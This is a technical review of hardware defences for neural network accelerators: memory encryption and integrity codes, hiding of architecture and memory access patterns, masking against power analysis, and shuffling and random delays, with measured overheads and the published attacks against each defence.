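An accelerator with a fixed schedule still sends its weights and intermediate results to external memory, where an observer can read them. Most of the designs that prevent this use counter-mode encryption. The accelerator combines the data with a string of unpredictable bits, called a pad, that it computes with the AES cipher:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key, address, version)

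The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. If the data are 10110010 and the pad is 01101100, the ciphertext is 11011110. Applying the same pad again restores the data. The pad does not depend on the data, so the accelerator can compute it while waiting for memory, and decryption adds almost no delay.

The version number changes each time the accelerator writes to an address. Without it, two writes to the same address would use the same pad. An observer could then XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and get the XOR of the two plaintexts.

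Encryption does not stop an attacker from altering the memory. To detect changes, the accelerator uses a secret key to compute an integrity code from each block's ciphertext, address and version number, and stores the code with the block. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for altered data. If the attacker replaces a block and its code with an older copy of both, the check also fails because the version number has changed.

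General-purpose processors have to store the version numbers too, since they cannot predict how often a program will write to each address. Intel's SGX used 56 bits for every 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage, and protected the version numbers with a tree of further codes. Fetching this extra data takes time.

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) avoids storing version numbers by using the accelerator's regular schedule. If a layer writes each result once, the image number and layer number are enough to form a version number that never repeats. With eight bits for the layer and 56 for the image, an accelerator that processes 1,000 images a second could run for over two million years before it needed a new key. Weights do not change during inference, so they can all share one version number.

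*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea in a design where the attached processor is untrusted. The processor chooses which layers to run, but none of its instructions can make the accelerator output unencrypted data. The processor also supplies the version numbers for reading, but a wrong number only makes the accelerator decrypt the data to nonsense.

A GuardNN prototype, based on AMD's open-source accelerator CHaiDNN, implemented the encryption on an FPGA. Encryption slowed four image classifiers by between 0.2% and 3.1%. In the configuration with 512 DSP blocks, each AES engine increased lookup table use by 8.2%, and the accelerator needed three engines to keep up with its memory, so encryption alone added about 25%. The prototype did not include integrity codes. Remote users also could not verify which design was running on the chip, because AMD's FPGAs did not support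 this at the time.

### The cost of integrity codes

Integrity codes can slow an accelerator much more than encryption does, but estimates of the slowdown differ widely. The table gives each design's slowdown relative to an unprotected accelerator, as measured by its developers and by later researchers who simulated it for comparison.

| Design | Test | Developers' figure | Later simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
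| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA | 0.2% to 3.1% | |
| GuardNN, with integrity codes | Simulation | About 5% | 44% |
| MGX | Simulation | Under 1% | 3% to 11% |

The 5% slowdown for GuardNN is an interpretation. The paper's text gives an average of "1.05%", but one of its tables gives a factor of 1.05 for one network, so the percentage is probably a misprint.

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the blocks. An eight-byte code for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to the traffic, while one for every 512 bytes adds 1.6%. Hua and colleagues matched the blocks to the 512 bytes that their accelerator writes at a time. In *Seculator*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022) got the 44% figure by simulating 64-byte blocks and fetching a code from memory with every one. They argue that large blocks are impractical because the next layer may need the data in a different order.

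Seculator, later renamed Securator, keeps one running total for each layer instead of storing a code for every block. The accelerator computes a code for each block it writes and combines the codes with XOR. It does the same when it reads the blocks back, and the two totals must match once the next layer has read everything. Each code includes the block's position because XOR gives the same total in any order, so an attacker could otherwise swap two blocks undetected. The accelerator detects tampering only after it has used the altered data.

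Seculator also generates version numbers with a small circuit. If a layer has two input channels and three output tiles, and writes its partial results after each channel, the version numbers are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Three parameters can describe such a sequence for every type of layer that Shrivastava and Sarangi examined. In simulation, Seculator was 16% faster than TNPU, an earlier design that stores a code for every block.

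*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses block sizes that fit the overlapping tiles of neighbouring layers, then combines the codes for each layer. In simulation, accelerators using this design were less than 1% slower than unprotected ones, compared with 3% to 11% for MGX. An extended version of the design, described in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), increased the energy used for memory access by less than 1.6%, also in simulation.

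In *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026) plan the checks before the network runs. In their example, a layer needs a tile of 5 by 5 values and each code covers two neighbouring values in a row, so the accelerator has to fetch 30 values and 15 codes to verify 25 values. Neighbouring tiles also overlap, so it checks some values more than once. Removing this repetition improved performance by 50.2% on average over earlier secure designs and cut the traffic for security data by 91.2%.

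SeDA's method for using fewer AES engines is less convincing. AES produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block normally needs four pads. Using the same pad for all four quarters would be unsafe because neural network data contain many zeros. Encrypting zeros produces the pad itself, so an observer could guess the pad from the most frequent ciphertext. SeDA therefore computes one pad and, for each quarter, XORs it with a different one of the round keys that AES derives from its main key.

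The pads for two quarters always differ by the XOR of the same two round keys. If both quarters contain zeros, XORing their ciphertexts reveals this difference, and the observer can use it in every other block as though those quarters shared a pad. The 2026 paper argues that the address and version number break up such patterns, but all four quarters share the same address and version number when the accelerator computes the pad. Computing a separate pad for each quarter would be safer if the chip has enough room.

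### What encryption leaves visible

These designs do not hide the architecture from an observer on the bus, because the address, size and timing of each transfer stay visible. GuardNN and MGX treat the architecture as public, and the 2026 extension of SeDA excludes it from its security goals. This is reasonable for a company that uses a published architecture with secret weights, but not for one that designed its own.

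Encrypted traffic can also reveal information about the input if the accelerator compresses zeros. Hua and colleagues tested several methods of leaving out zeros and counted how often ResNet-50 accessed its intermediate data for different images under each one.

| Method | Fewest accesses | Most accesses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing non-zero values with their positions | 1,936,000 | 2,239,000 | 16% |
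| Storing the lengths of runs of zeros | 1,322,000 | 1,426,000 | 8% |
| Leaving out channels that are mostly zero | 1,796,000 | 1,827,000 | 2% |

MGX encrypts all three kinds of traffic correctly, but an observer can still count the transfers. GuardNN claims protection against timing and memory side channels only for accelerators that do not prune data in this way. Padding the traffic to the highest count in the table would not be completely safe, because another image might need more.

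### Rounding up run times

A designer who wants to hide the architecture can start with the run time of each layer. Suppose an observer knows that the first layer processes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and has one of three filter sizes and one of three numbers of filters. An engine with 1,024 multipliers at 200 MHz would take the following times to run the layer.

| Filter size | 32 filters | 64 filters | 128 filters |
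|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.21 ms | 0.42 ms | 0.85 ms |
| 5 by 5 | 0.59 ms | 1.18 ms | 2.35 ms |
| 7 by 7 | 1.15 ms | 2.30 ms | 4.61 ms |

All nine layers have different run times, so a precise measurement identifies the layer. The designer can allow only a few run times and make each layer wait until the next allowed time. The overhead below is the increase in total run time for all nine layers.

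| Allowed run times | Extra time | Layers that share each run time |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0% | 1 |
| 0.59, 1.18, 2.35 and 4.61 ms | 7% | 3, 3, 2 and 1 |
| 0.59, 1.18 and 4.61 ms | 40% | 3, 3 and 3 |
| 1.18 and 4.61 ms | 53% | 6 and 3 |
| 4.61 ms | 204% | 9 |

Using four run times adds little overhead but leaves the largest layer fully exposed. Using three always leaves the observer with three possibilities, and knowing the rule or repeating the measurement does not narrow them down. Random delays are weaker because an observer can average them out.

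The protection disappears if the observer can also watch the memory bus. The three layers that share a run time of 0.59 milliseconds have 864, 1,728 and 2,400 weights, so the observer can identify each one by the number of weights fetched. To hide the difference, the accelerator would have to fetch 2,400 weights for each of the three layers and write as many results as the layer with 64 filters does.

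Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated this kind of padding in an extended design called Seculator+. They enlarged a 32 by 32 pixel layer with meaningless data in several steps, up to 192 by 192, which is 36 times as many values. The simulation measured how much time the padding added but did not test how much an observer could still learn. In their later work on SparseLock, they noted that padding does not hide all the places where the accelerator reads back data it has just written, so some layer boundaries remain visible. They also noted that padding with zeros fails if the accelerator compresses its data, because compression removes the zeros.

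### Hiding the addresses

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which data a program uses. It moves and re-encrypts data as the program runs, and makes extra accesses so that an observer cannot connect an address with its contents. The usual definition does not require ORAM to hide the total number of accesses, so a designer who wants to conceal the size of a network still has to add padding.

ORAM adds too much memory traffic for most accelerators. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, note that even the best schemes need at least about log *N* accesses for each access in the original program, where *N* is the number of addresses. A network with 62 million one-byte weights, stored in blocks of 64 bytes, fills almost a million addresses. Log₂ *N* is then about 20, so an accelerator whose speed is limited by memory could become about 20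 times slower.

Liu and colleagues use an oblivious shuffle instead. The accelerator reads a set of data, re-encrypts it and writes it back in a secret random order, using the same sequence of accesses whatever the order. It can then use each item at its new address with no extra accesses. Shuffling and then reading *N* items takes a number of accesses proportional to *N*, compared with *N* log *N* for ORAM.

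The accelerator further reduces overhead by shuffling only the data it uses around the boundary between two layers. An observer can recognise the shuffling and tell that the boundary lies within the shuffled section, but not exactly where. The design also randomises the layout of the whole memory and adds dummy accesses inside the shuffled sections.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence against an observer who knows how it works and can tell shuffled accesses from normal ones. This observer has to try every possible position for each layer boundary. If each shuffled section covers 1,024 cycles, the start and end of a single layer have about a million possible combinations, each giving a different set of equations for the layer's dimensions.

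The tests used simulated memory traces from four small networks with four to eight layers. Without the defence, the observer had to solve at most nine sets of equations and was left with at most eight possible architectures. Liu and colleagues found that the defence made the difficulty grow exponentially, while its relative overhead in memory accesses did not increase with network depth.

Their observer does not use knowledge of how people design networks, which could undo much of the protection. With sections of 1,024 addresses, the two boundaries leave the number of weights uncertain by at most 2,048, or about 0.3% of the true 614,400 for the second layer of AlexNet. If the observer knows that the input has 96 channels, and assumes that the filter width is an odd number above one and the number of filters a multiple of 16, only the correct layer fits, with 256 filters of 5 by 5 pixels.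 The designer could shuffle larger sections to leave more possibilities, but this would take more memory accesses.

### Compression and fixed-size bins

SparseLock (2023) changes both the amount of data that crosses the bus and the data's location. The accelerator divides the data into tiles, compresses and encrypts each one, and packs several into a bin of fixed size. It always fetches a whole bin, so an observer cannot see the size of an individual tile or the boundaries between tiles. The compressed size also depends on the data, which makes it harder to infer a layer's dimensions from the total traffic.

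SparseLock is meant to stop HuffDuff, an attack that infers filter sizes from small changes in the size of the compressed output. Changes that small will often leave the number of bins the same. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that SparseLock is about 47% faster than DNNCloak, an earlier defence, mainly because it compresses the data better. This comparison does not show how much slower SparseLock is than an unprotected accelerator.

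The security claim rests on the difficulty of working out a bin's contents from the outside, which is related to bin packing, a computationally hard problem. This is a weak guarantee because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for most real networks, and an observer who only wants a layer's size does not need to know what is in each bin.

The statistical tests are more direct evidence. One of them measures Fisher information, which limits how precisely an observer can estimate an unknown quantity θ, such as the width of a layer. If an estimate T is correct on average, its variance is at least

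Var(T) ≥ 1 / FI(θ)

If the Fisher information is 0.01, for example, the variance is at least 100, so the typical error is at least 10. If the observer combines 100 independent measurements, the information is 100 times as large and the minimum error falls to 1. An observer who already knows which widths are common can also do better than this limit.

SparseLock's threat model lets the observer choose the inputs, so the observer could look for an image that almost fills a bin. One more non-zero value might then make the accelerator use another bin, which is visible on the bus. An evaluator should therefore test a binning defence with inputs close to a bin's limit as well as with ordinary images.

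## Masking the computation

A fixed schedule and encrypted memory do not stop correlation power analysis (CPA), in which an attacker predicts how many bits will flip for each guess of a weight. Masking prevents this prediction by splitting each value into random shares and computing on the shares without recombining them along the way. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers cannot predict any single share.

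### One bit in two shares

To mask a secret bit *x*, a circuit draws a random bit *r* and stores two shares, *r* and *x* ⊕ *r*. Each share is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of *x*. If the power draw equals the number of ones in the shares, its mean is 1 for both values of *x*, but its variance is 1 when *x* = 0 and 0 when *x* = 1. Masking therefore removes first-order leakage (in the mean) but not second-order leakage (in the variance).

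The noise determines how much harder the second-order attack is. Suppose each 1 draws one unit of power and the measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of σ units. To reach an expected t of 4.5, an evaluator needs 40.5σ² traces per group for an unmasked bit and 81(σ⁴ + σ²) for a masked one.

| Noise (σ) | Unmasked bit | Masked bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 162 |
| 10 | 4,050 | 818,000 |
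| 20 | 16,200 | 13 million |

Masking barely slows an attacker down when there is little noise. Doubling the noise from 10 to 20 units multiplies the number of traces the attacker needs by four for an unmasked bit and by 16 for a masked one. Researchers usually test masked circuits on low-noise boards, where second-order attacks need far fewer traces than they would on a noisy product.

### Boolean and arithmetic shares

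The shares above are Boolean, meaning that XORing them restores the secret. Arithmetic shares instead add up to the secret, with totals wrapping around at a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 256, a circuit could split 50 into 200 and 106, since their sum, 306, wraps around to 50.

To add 50 and 30, the circuit adds the first shares (200 + 90, which wraps around to 34) and the second shares (106 + 196, which wraps around to 46). The results add up to 80, and the circuit never combined two shares of the same number. It can also multiply each share by a weight separately, so the weighted sums that make up most of a neural network take little more than twice the work.

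Comparisons are harder to mask. ReLU depends on whether a sum is negative, but neither arithmetic share reveals the sign, which depends on the carries from adding the shares. With Boolean shares, each bit of the number has its own pair of shares, so the circuit can work on the sign bit directly.

Additions are expensive with Boolean shares because computing each carry takes several AND operations. An AND of two shared bits expands into four terms:

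(a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The circuit cannot simply combine the first two terms, because a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ equals a₀b, which depends on the secret *b*. A common solution, domain-oriented masking, adds the same fresh random bit *r* to the two terms that mix different shares:

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

The random bit cancels out when c₀ and c₁ come together, but until then it hides the mixed terms.

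*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of masking for a 15-bit adder. Boolean masking takes about 716 lookup tables and 45 random bits per clock cycle. Arithmetic masking takes 15 random bits and a second ordinary adder, which it estimates at five to ten lookup tables. A network computes both sums and comparisons, so the design that uses the fewest resources switches between the two kinds of share, and the circuits that convert between them must also not leak.

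### Glitches and the probing model

These formulas assume that signals arrive in the right order. On a real chip, some paths are slower than others, so a gate's output may change several times before it settles. These temporary values, called glitches, also draw power.

Dubey and colleagues describe how a glitch can expose a secret in an older type of masked AND gate. The gate starts with *r* and adds the four products one at a time. If a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ arrive before *r*, the output is briefly a₀b, without a mask, so the circuit leaks even though the formula is correct. Their masked accelerator, BoMaNet, uses added flip-flops to hold the signals back so that they arrive together.

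Designers can use the probing model to prove that a masked circuit is secure. In this model, an attacker can read the value on any one wire, and the circuit is first-order secure if no wire's value depends on the secret. For higher orders, the attacker can read several wires at once.

In the glitch-extended version of the model, a probe on a wire also reads every signal that feeds into it, back to the last register, because a glitch could expose any combination of those signals. In the older AND gate, one probe can read both b₀ and b₁, and so learn *b*. Domain-oriented masking puts a register after a₀b₁ ⊕ r. A probe in front of the register reads a₀, b₁ and *r*, which reveal neither secret. This protection requires the two inputs to have independent shares. If both inputs were the same bit with the same shares, the probe would read both shares of that bit.

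A proof for a complete accelerator is usually infeasible, so designers prove small circuits secure and build the network from them.

### MaskedNet and the sign bit

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) presented the first neural network accelerator with a defence against power analysis. It recognises handwritten digits using a network with one-bit weights and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. A tree of adders on a Kintex-7 FPGA computes up to 1,024 additions in parallel.

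MaskedNet splits each pixel into two arithmetic shares and sends them through the same adders one after the other. This increased the run time from 3,192 to 7,248 cycles, a factor of 2.3, and the number of lookup tables by a factor of 2.7. The paper's abstract lists factors of 2.8 for latency and 2.3 for area, which do not match its table and may be swapped.

The shares were not perfectly random, because neural networks normally use ordinary subtraction, which does not wrap around. If a pixel *a* and a random number *r* both lie between 0 and 255, the share *a* − *r* is zero or positive with probability (*a* + 1)/256, which is 79% for a pixel of 200 and 20% for a pixel of 50. The sign of the share therefore depends on the pixel. The weight determines whether the circuit adds or subtracts the pixel, so an attacker who knows the pixel can use the sign to test guesses about the weight.

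Dubey and colleagues left the sign bit unmasked and built its circuit from gates designed to draw the same power for every value, but the circuit's leakage became significant after about 40,000 traces.

An attack on MaskedNet succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but failed with 100,000 traces when they were on. A second-order attack on the activation function succeeded after about 3,700 traces even with the random numbers on. The board had little noise, and the one-bit example suggests that masking protects only weakly against second-order attacks when noise is low.

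### BoMaNet and ModuloNET

BoMaNet avoids the sign problem by using Boolean shares for every operation. It needs 5.3 times as many lookup tables as the unmasked version but only 1.04 times as many cycles.

Each masked addition in BoMaNet takes 100 cycles, and the next addition for the same neuron cannot start until it has finished. To keep the adder busy, BoMaNet works on 101 neurons in turn. Storing and managing their partial sums accounts for about two-thirds of the lookup tables that masking adds, compared with 12% for the masked adder.

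Masking adds little to BoMaNet's run time relative to the unmasked design, which is already slow. BoMaNet uses a single adder and takes about 2.94 million cycles per image, roughly 400 times as many as MaskedNet. First-order tests on two million traces showed no leakage after the pixels had entered the circuit. Second-order leakage was visible only in a separate test of isolated AND gates, at 500,000 traces.

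*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version with a faster adder, which reduced the delay from 100 to 31 cycles. The product of area and run time fell from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unmasked design. A variant that builds the masked adder from larger lookup tables halved this product, but showed first-order leakage after 270,000 traces. The paper also combines masking with a random order of operations.

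ModuloNET changes the neural network to suit the masking. All sums wrap around at a modulus, and the upper half of the range stands for negative numbers, so there is no separate sign bit to leak. The accelerator uses arithmetic shares for the weighted sums and Boolean shares for activation functions and comparisons. It needs 34.2% fewer flip-flops and 42.6% fewer lookup tables than BoMaNet, with almost the same run time. The savings are smaller than in the adder comparison because the conversion circuits, masked comparisons and random number generators also take up space.

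Choosing the modulus involves a compromise, because a small one can give different sums the same value. In software tests on networks larger than the ones on the FPGA, wrapping the sums reduced accuracy from 99.04% to 98.77% on handwritten digits and from 88.60% to 87.83% on small colour photographs.

ModuloNET also has a version with a convolutional layer and max-pooling. With one-bit values, the maximum of a window is 1 if any value in it is 1, so a masked AND gate with inverted inputs and output can compute it. This version needs only 1.9 times as many lookup tables as its unmasked counterpart. Much of the additional logic in a convolutional design controls the order of operations, which is public and does not need masking.

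At the clock speed of the leakage tests, the full-size digit network would have taken 1.9 seconds per image, so Dubey and colleagues reduced each hidden layer to 64 neurons. They found no first-order leakage with one million traces per group, or in a short section of the run with ten million traces. The larger network repeats the same steps on the same masked circuits, so it probably behaves similarly, but compiling it changes the chip's layout, which can affect leakage.

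### More flexible designs and larger numbers

Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues attached a masked coprocessor to a RISC-V processor on an FPGA in *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (2023). Programmers can set each layer's size in C and switch masking on or off for each layer. A company that adapts a published network could therefore mask only the layers it has retrained.

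Without masking, the coprocessor uses both of its arithmetic circuits to process different data, so a layer runs about twice as fast. A network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs took 4,997 cycles without masking and 10,150 with it. An attack on the unmasked version succeeded after 6,000 traces, while the same attack on the masked version failed with one million.

All four designs in the table use one-bit weights.

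| Design | Hidden layers | Cycles, unmasked | Cycles, masked | Increase in lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Three of 1,024 neurons | 3,192 | 7,248 | 2.7 times |
| BoMaNet | Three of 1,010 neurons | 2.85 million | 2.94 million | 5.3 times |
| ModuloNET | Three of 1,024 neurons | 2.913 million | 2.914 million | 3.1 times |
| RISC-V coprocessor | Two of 64 neurons | 4,997 | 10,150 | No separate unmasked version |

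Most commercial accelerators use wider numbers. Dubey and colleagues describe how to extend the coprocessor to eight-bit weights and convolutions. ReLU then becomes a masked AND of the inverted top bit with each of the other bits, and max-pooling needs a full masked comparison.

Researchers in Munich built a masked FPGA accelerator with fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers with a fixed scale. With four binary places, for example, the circuit stores 2.75 as 44. Floating-point numbers are harder to mask because splitting them into shares loses precision. The accelerator showed no leakage in a t-test with two million measurements. It was up to 38 times faster than masked software and had about 4.1 times the throughput of other masked hardware.

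A fixed-point circuit has to rescale its results after multiplications. Rescaling each share separately can give a wrong answer, so a masked design has to correct or avoid such errors. For example, with a modulus of 256, the shares 200 and 100 represent 44. Dividing each share by four gives 50 and 25, which add up to 75 instead of 11.

Masked FPGA accelerators still run networks far smaller than commercial ones. A literature search for 2025 and 2026 found no larger masked network on an FPGA. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents masked software for one-bit networks that runs 42% faster than an earlier method on an x86 processor. Its network has 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs, or about 407,000 weights. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, an overview from November 2026, still cites ModuloNET and the 4.7- to 5.4-fold overhead from 2021 on masked network hardware. ModuloNET's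 digit network has about 2.9 million one-bit weights, while the image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million weights, usually of eight bits or more.

### Leakage from a hot chip

In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) tested whether ModuloNET's protection holds when the chip is hot. The original design files were not public, so they used the published description to rebuild the accelerator on an Artix-7 FPGA, with 100 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer.

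The rebuilt version leaked even at normal temperature in a test with 100,000 traces. A verification tool traced the problem to the circuit that converts Boolean shares into arithmetic ones. This circuit passed the ordinary probing test but failed the glitch-extended one. It read one-bit shares from memory and then extended them with random bits. When Mehta and colleagues added the random bits before storing the shares, a test with two million traces detected no leakage.

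Dubey and colleagues proved the conversion circuits secure only in the weaker model, which ignores glitches, and suggested replacing them to get a stronger guarantee. They also detected no leakage in their measurements, so the circuit they tested may have differed from the published diagram.

In the main experiment, Mehta and colleagues heated the chip through its own memory. An attacker who chooses the inputs can keep many memory bits switching, which uses power and produces heat. On a similar board with a temperature sensor, the chip reached 72.9 °C, compared with 42.1 °C for ordinary inputs. The chip stayed within its permitted operating range, so an overheating alarm would not have stopped the attack.

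The corrected design then showed first-order leakage. The table gives the approximate number of traces that CPA needed against two parts of the network.

| Masking | Chip | Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Normal | First-order | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| On | Normal | First-order | Failed with 1 million | Failed with 500,000 |
| On | Normal | Second-order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
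| On | Heated by its memory | First-order | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| On | Heated in a climate chamber | First-order | 70,000 | 110,000 |

Heat clearly made a failed first-order attack succeed. The exact trace counts are less reliable, because the attack on the hidden layer needed fewer traces from the masked design in the climate chamber than from the unmasked design at normal temperature. Second-order attacks also worked on the cooler chip, and they needed no more traces than the attacks on the chip heated by its own memory. An attacker who can use second-order statistics may therefore gain little from the heat.

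A leakage test requires fixed inputs for part of the time, so Mehta and colleagues also added 120 blocks of memory that kept switching during the test as an artificial source of heat. They argue that a full-size accelerator would have enough input memory of its own. They compared the correct weights with 14 wrong guesses and did not extract the whole network.

### The assumption that failed

Masking assumes that each share contributes to the power draw independently. Suppose that in the one-bit example, the circuits for the two shares affect each other through their common power supply, so that two ones draw 2.1 units instead of 2. The mean is then 1.05 for a secret of 0 and still 1 for a secret of 1, so first-order leakage has returned even though the shares are still perfectly random. With a noise level of 10 units, an evaluator would need about 1.6 million traces per group to detect it.

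Heat changes how quickly transistors switch, and therefore how the two circuits affect each other. When Mehta and colleagues raised the surrounding temperature from 25 to 61.5 °C, the delay of a chain of ten lookup tables fell from 85 to 77 picoseconds. The glitch-extended probing model describes which signals can reach a wire, but not how separate circuits disturb each other's power supply. Earlier climate-chamber experiments had found the same problem in masked encryption circuits, and Dubey and colleagues had mentioned it as a limitation of ModuloNET.

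Mehta and colleagues discuss two remedies but do not test them. The first is to divide the on-chip memory so that it uses less power, although nobody knows how this would affect leakage from a masked design. The second is to keep the inputs in external memory, which would prevent the attacker from heating the chip this way but could slow the accelerator. Storing the inputs in flip-flops instead heated the chip even more, to 83.9 °C. In the meantime, an evaluator can repeat the leakage test on a hot chip, using the workload that heats it most.

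### What masking leaves exposed

Masking protects the values inside a computation, and these accelerators use it to keep the weights secret, but not the user's image. The pixels enter the circuit before it splits them into shares, and tests of BoMaNet and the coprocessor showed leakage at that point. The weights are also stored in memory without being split into shares. The masks prevent ordinary CPA because the attacker cannot predict what the circuit multiplies by each weight, but ModuloNET's threat model excludes attackers who first practise on a similar device.

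The network's architecture remains visible under masking. Each hidden layer appears as a distinct band in the coprocessor's power traces, and masking makes the bands more pronounced because the random number generators are also running. If the owner masks only some layers, an observer can probably tell which ones from their run time and power, and so learn which layers the owner considers valuable. Masking does not make the timing constant either, so all four designs rely on a separate fixed schedule for that. They also keep their weights on the chip to avoid leakage through external memory.

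Protection against second-order attacks requires at least three shares. A masked AND then has nine products instead of four and needs three fresh random bits instead of one. Simply adding shares to first-order circuits has often produced new leaks when designers connected the resulting circuits. None of these accelerators includes second-order masking.

Even first-order masking needs many random bits. BoMaNet uses 73 per cycle, or about 27 megabytes for one 784-pixel image. ModuloNET uses 96 per cycle, because it needs fewer in the adder but more elsewhere. A faster accelerator with 100 copies of ModuloNET's circuit would need 9,600 random bits per cycle if each copy had its own masks.

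A generator on the chip produces these bits by expanding a short secret key into a long sequence. The generator in BoMaNet can produce 2⁶⁴ bits from an 80-bit key, enough for more than 300 years at the accelerator's clock speed. An attacker who learned the key and the generator's starting state could calculate every mask, and the accelerator would then be as easy to attack as an unmasked one.

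## Hiding the signal

Hiding makes the effect of each value on the power trace weaker or harder to locate, without changing the value itself. Masking instead makes each value unpredictable, but can make a circuit several times larger. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) note in *Make Shuffling Great Again* that an attacker with enough measurements can generally overcome hiding. Designers therefore judge a hiding method by how many more traces an attacker must collect.

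### Shuffling

A circuit can add a neuron's products in any order without changing the sum, and it can compute the neurons in a layer in any order because they do not depend on each other. Shuffling picks a new random order for each inference. Correlation power analysis (CPA) compares traces at a fixed point in time, and with shuffling, the targeted multiplication happens at that point in only some of the traces.

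Suppose the multiplication is equally likely to happen at any of *k* positions. At any one position, only one trace in *k* contains the signal, and the others contain the power of unrelated operations. The total variation stays about the same, so the correlation for the correct guess falls from ρ to

ρ₁ = ρ / k

The number of traces an attacker needs grows with 1/ρ², so it rises by a factor of k². The attacker can regain part of this by adding up the power at all *k* positions. The sum always contains the signal, but also the variation from all the other positions, which makes its variance *k* times as large:

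ρₛ = ρ / √k

The attack then needs only *k* times as many traces as it would without shuffling. The baseline in the table is an attack that needs 1,000 traces on an unshuffled circuit.

| Positions | Traces, using one position | Traces, summing all positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 64 | 4.1 million | 64,000 |
| 1,024 | 1.05 billion | 1.02 million |

Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to their masked accelerator for one-bit weights. The circuit starts each layer at a random neuron, continues to the last one and returns to the beginning. This took only 16 more lookup tables and ten more flip-flops, because the circuit simply starts reading the weights at a different address. They estimate that an attacker needs about a million times as many traces when there are 1,024 possible starting points.

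That estimate is for an attacker who looks at a single position. Summing across positions could reduce the factor to about 1,000, although both formulas assume that the other operations use unrelated data. The shuffled neurons in this design all receive the same inputs, so their combined power could favour a wrong guess, as it did in the Artix-7 experiment with parallel multipliers.

An attacker can also convert each trace into a frequency spectrum, which shows how strong a pattern is but little about when it occurs. The masked and shuffled design passed a first-order test on two million traces converted this way. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the masking, so the test does not show how well shuffling would work alone. They also report that shuffling extended the masked design's second-order security to at least three million traces.

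Parallel accelerators have fewer positions to shuffle. If 16 units compute a layer of 64 neurons in four rounds, shuffling the order of the rounds multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by at most 16. The designer can add positions by also shuffling the inputs within each round.

### Keeping the order secret

Starting at a random neuron allows only as many orders as there are neurons, so an attacker who locates the first neuron in a trace knows the whole order. The Fisher–Yates algorithm can produce every possible order with equal probability. It works backwards through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one at or before its position.

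Each swap needs a random number from a different range, while hardware generators usually produce numbers from ranges whose sizes are powers of two. Suppose the circuit needs a number from 0 to 5 and has three random bits, which give 0 to 7. If it divides by six and keeps the remainder, 0 and 1 come up twice as often as the other numbers. It can avoid the bias by discarding 6 and 7 and drawing again, but then its run time varies. Dubey and colleagues chose the random starting point partly to avoid this problem.

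The division can also reveal the order. Puškáč and colleagues describe an attack by Ganesan and colleagues that recovers the numbers in each division from power measurements. The attacker can then reverse every swap and put the pieces of the trace back in order. The attack broke the shuffling method behind two earlier software defences. The developers of one defence had estimated that attacking a small network, with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, would take about 47 million measurements.

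Puškáč and colleagues mask the random number before dividing, then remove the mask with additions and subtractions. On an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller, a 100-neuron layer ran 4% slower than with the original shuffling method, and a 1,000-neuron layer ran 0.49% slower. CPA on the protected network failed. Their algorithm subtracts only if a comparison succeeds, so an implementer also has to make that step constant-time.

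On an FPGA, a designer can build a dedicated shuffling circuit instead. *BlackJack* (2023) presents one for neural networks that handles any number of operations, whereas earlier hardware for shuffling AES encryption needed the number to be a power of two.

### Random delays and constant time

Random delays also move an operation to an unpredictable point in the trace, but they change the total run time. They conflict with constant-time design if a designer uses them to cover up timing that depends on secret data. For a circuit that takes time *f(s)* for a secret *s* and adds a random delay *R*, the average run time is

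average(T) = f(s) + average(R)

Averaging repeated measurements removes the effect of random delays and leaves the timing difference between secrets. If neither the computation time nor the random delay depends on the secret, the variation in total time does not reveal it. A designer should therefore make the circuit constant-time first and add random delays only to obscure the power trace.

An engineer can check this with the same formal tools as before by giving both copies of the circuit the same random numbers but different secrets. If the observable events always match, only the random numbers affect the timing.

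In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) used delays to hide timing differences between activation functions on an ARM Cortex-M4. The delays raised the average time from 0.02 to 6.31 milliseconds for ReLU and from 0.52 to 6.81 for tanh, so the difference between the two averages remained about half a millisecond.

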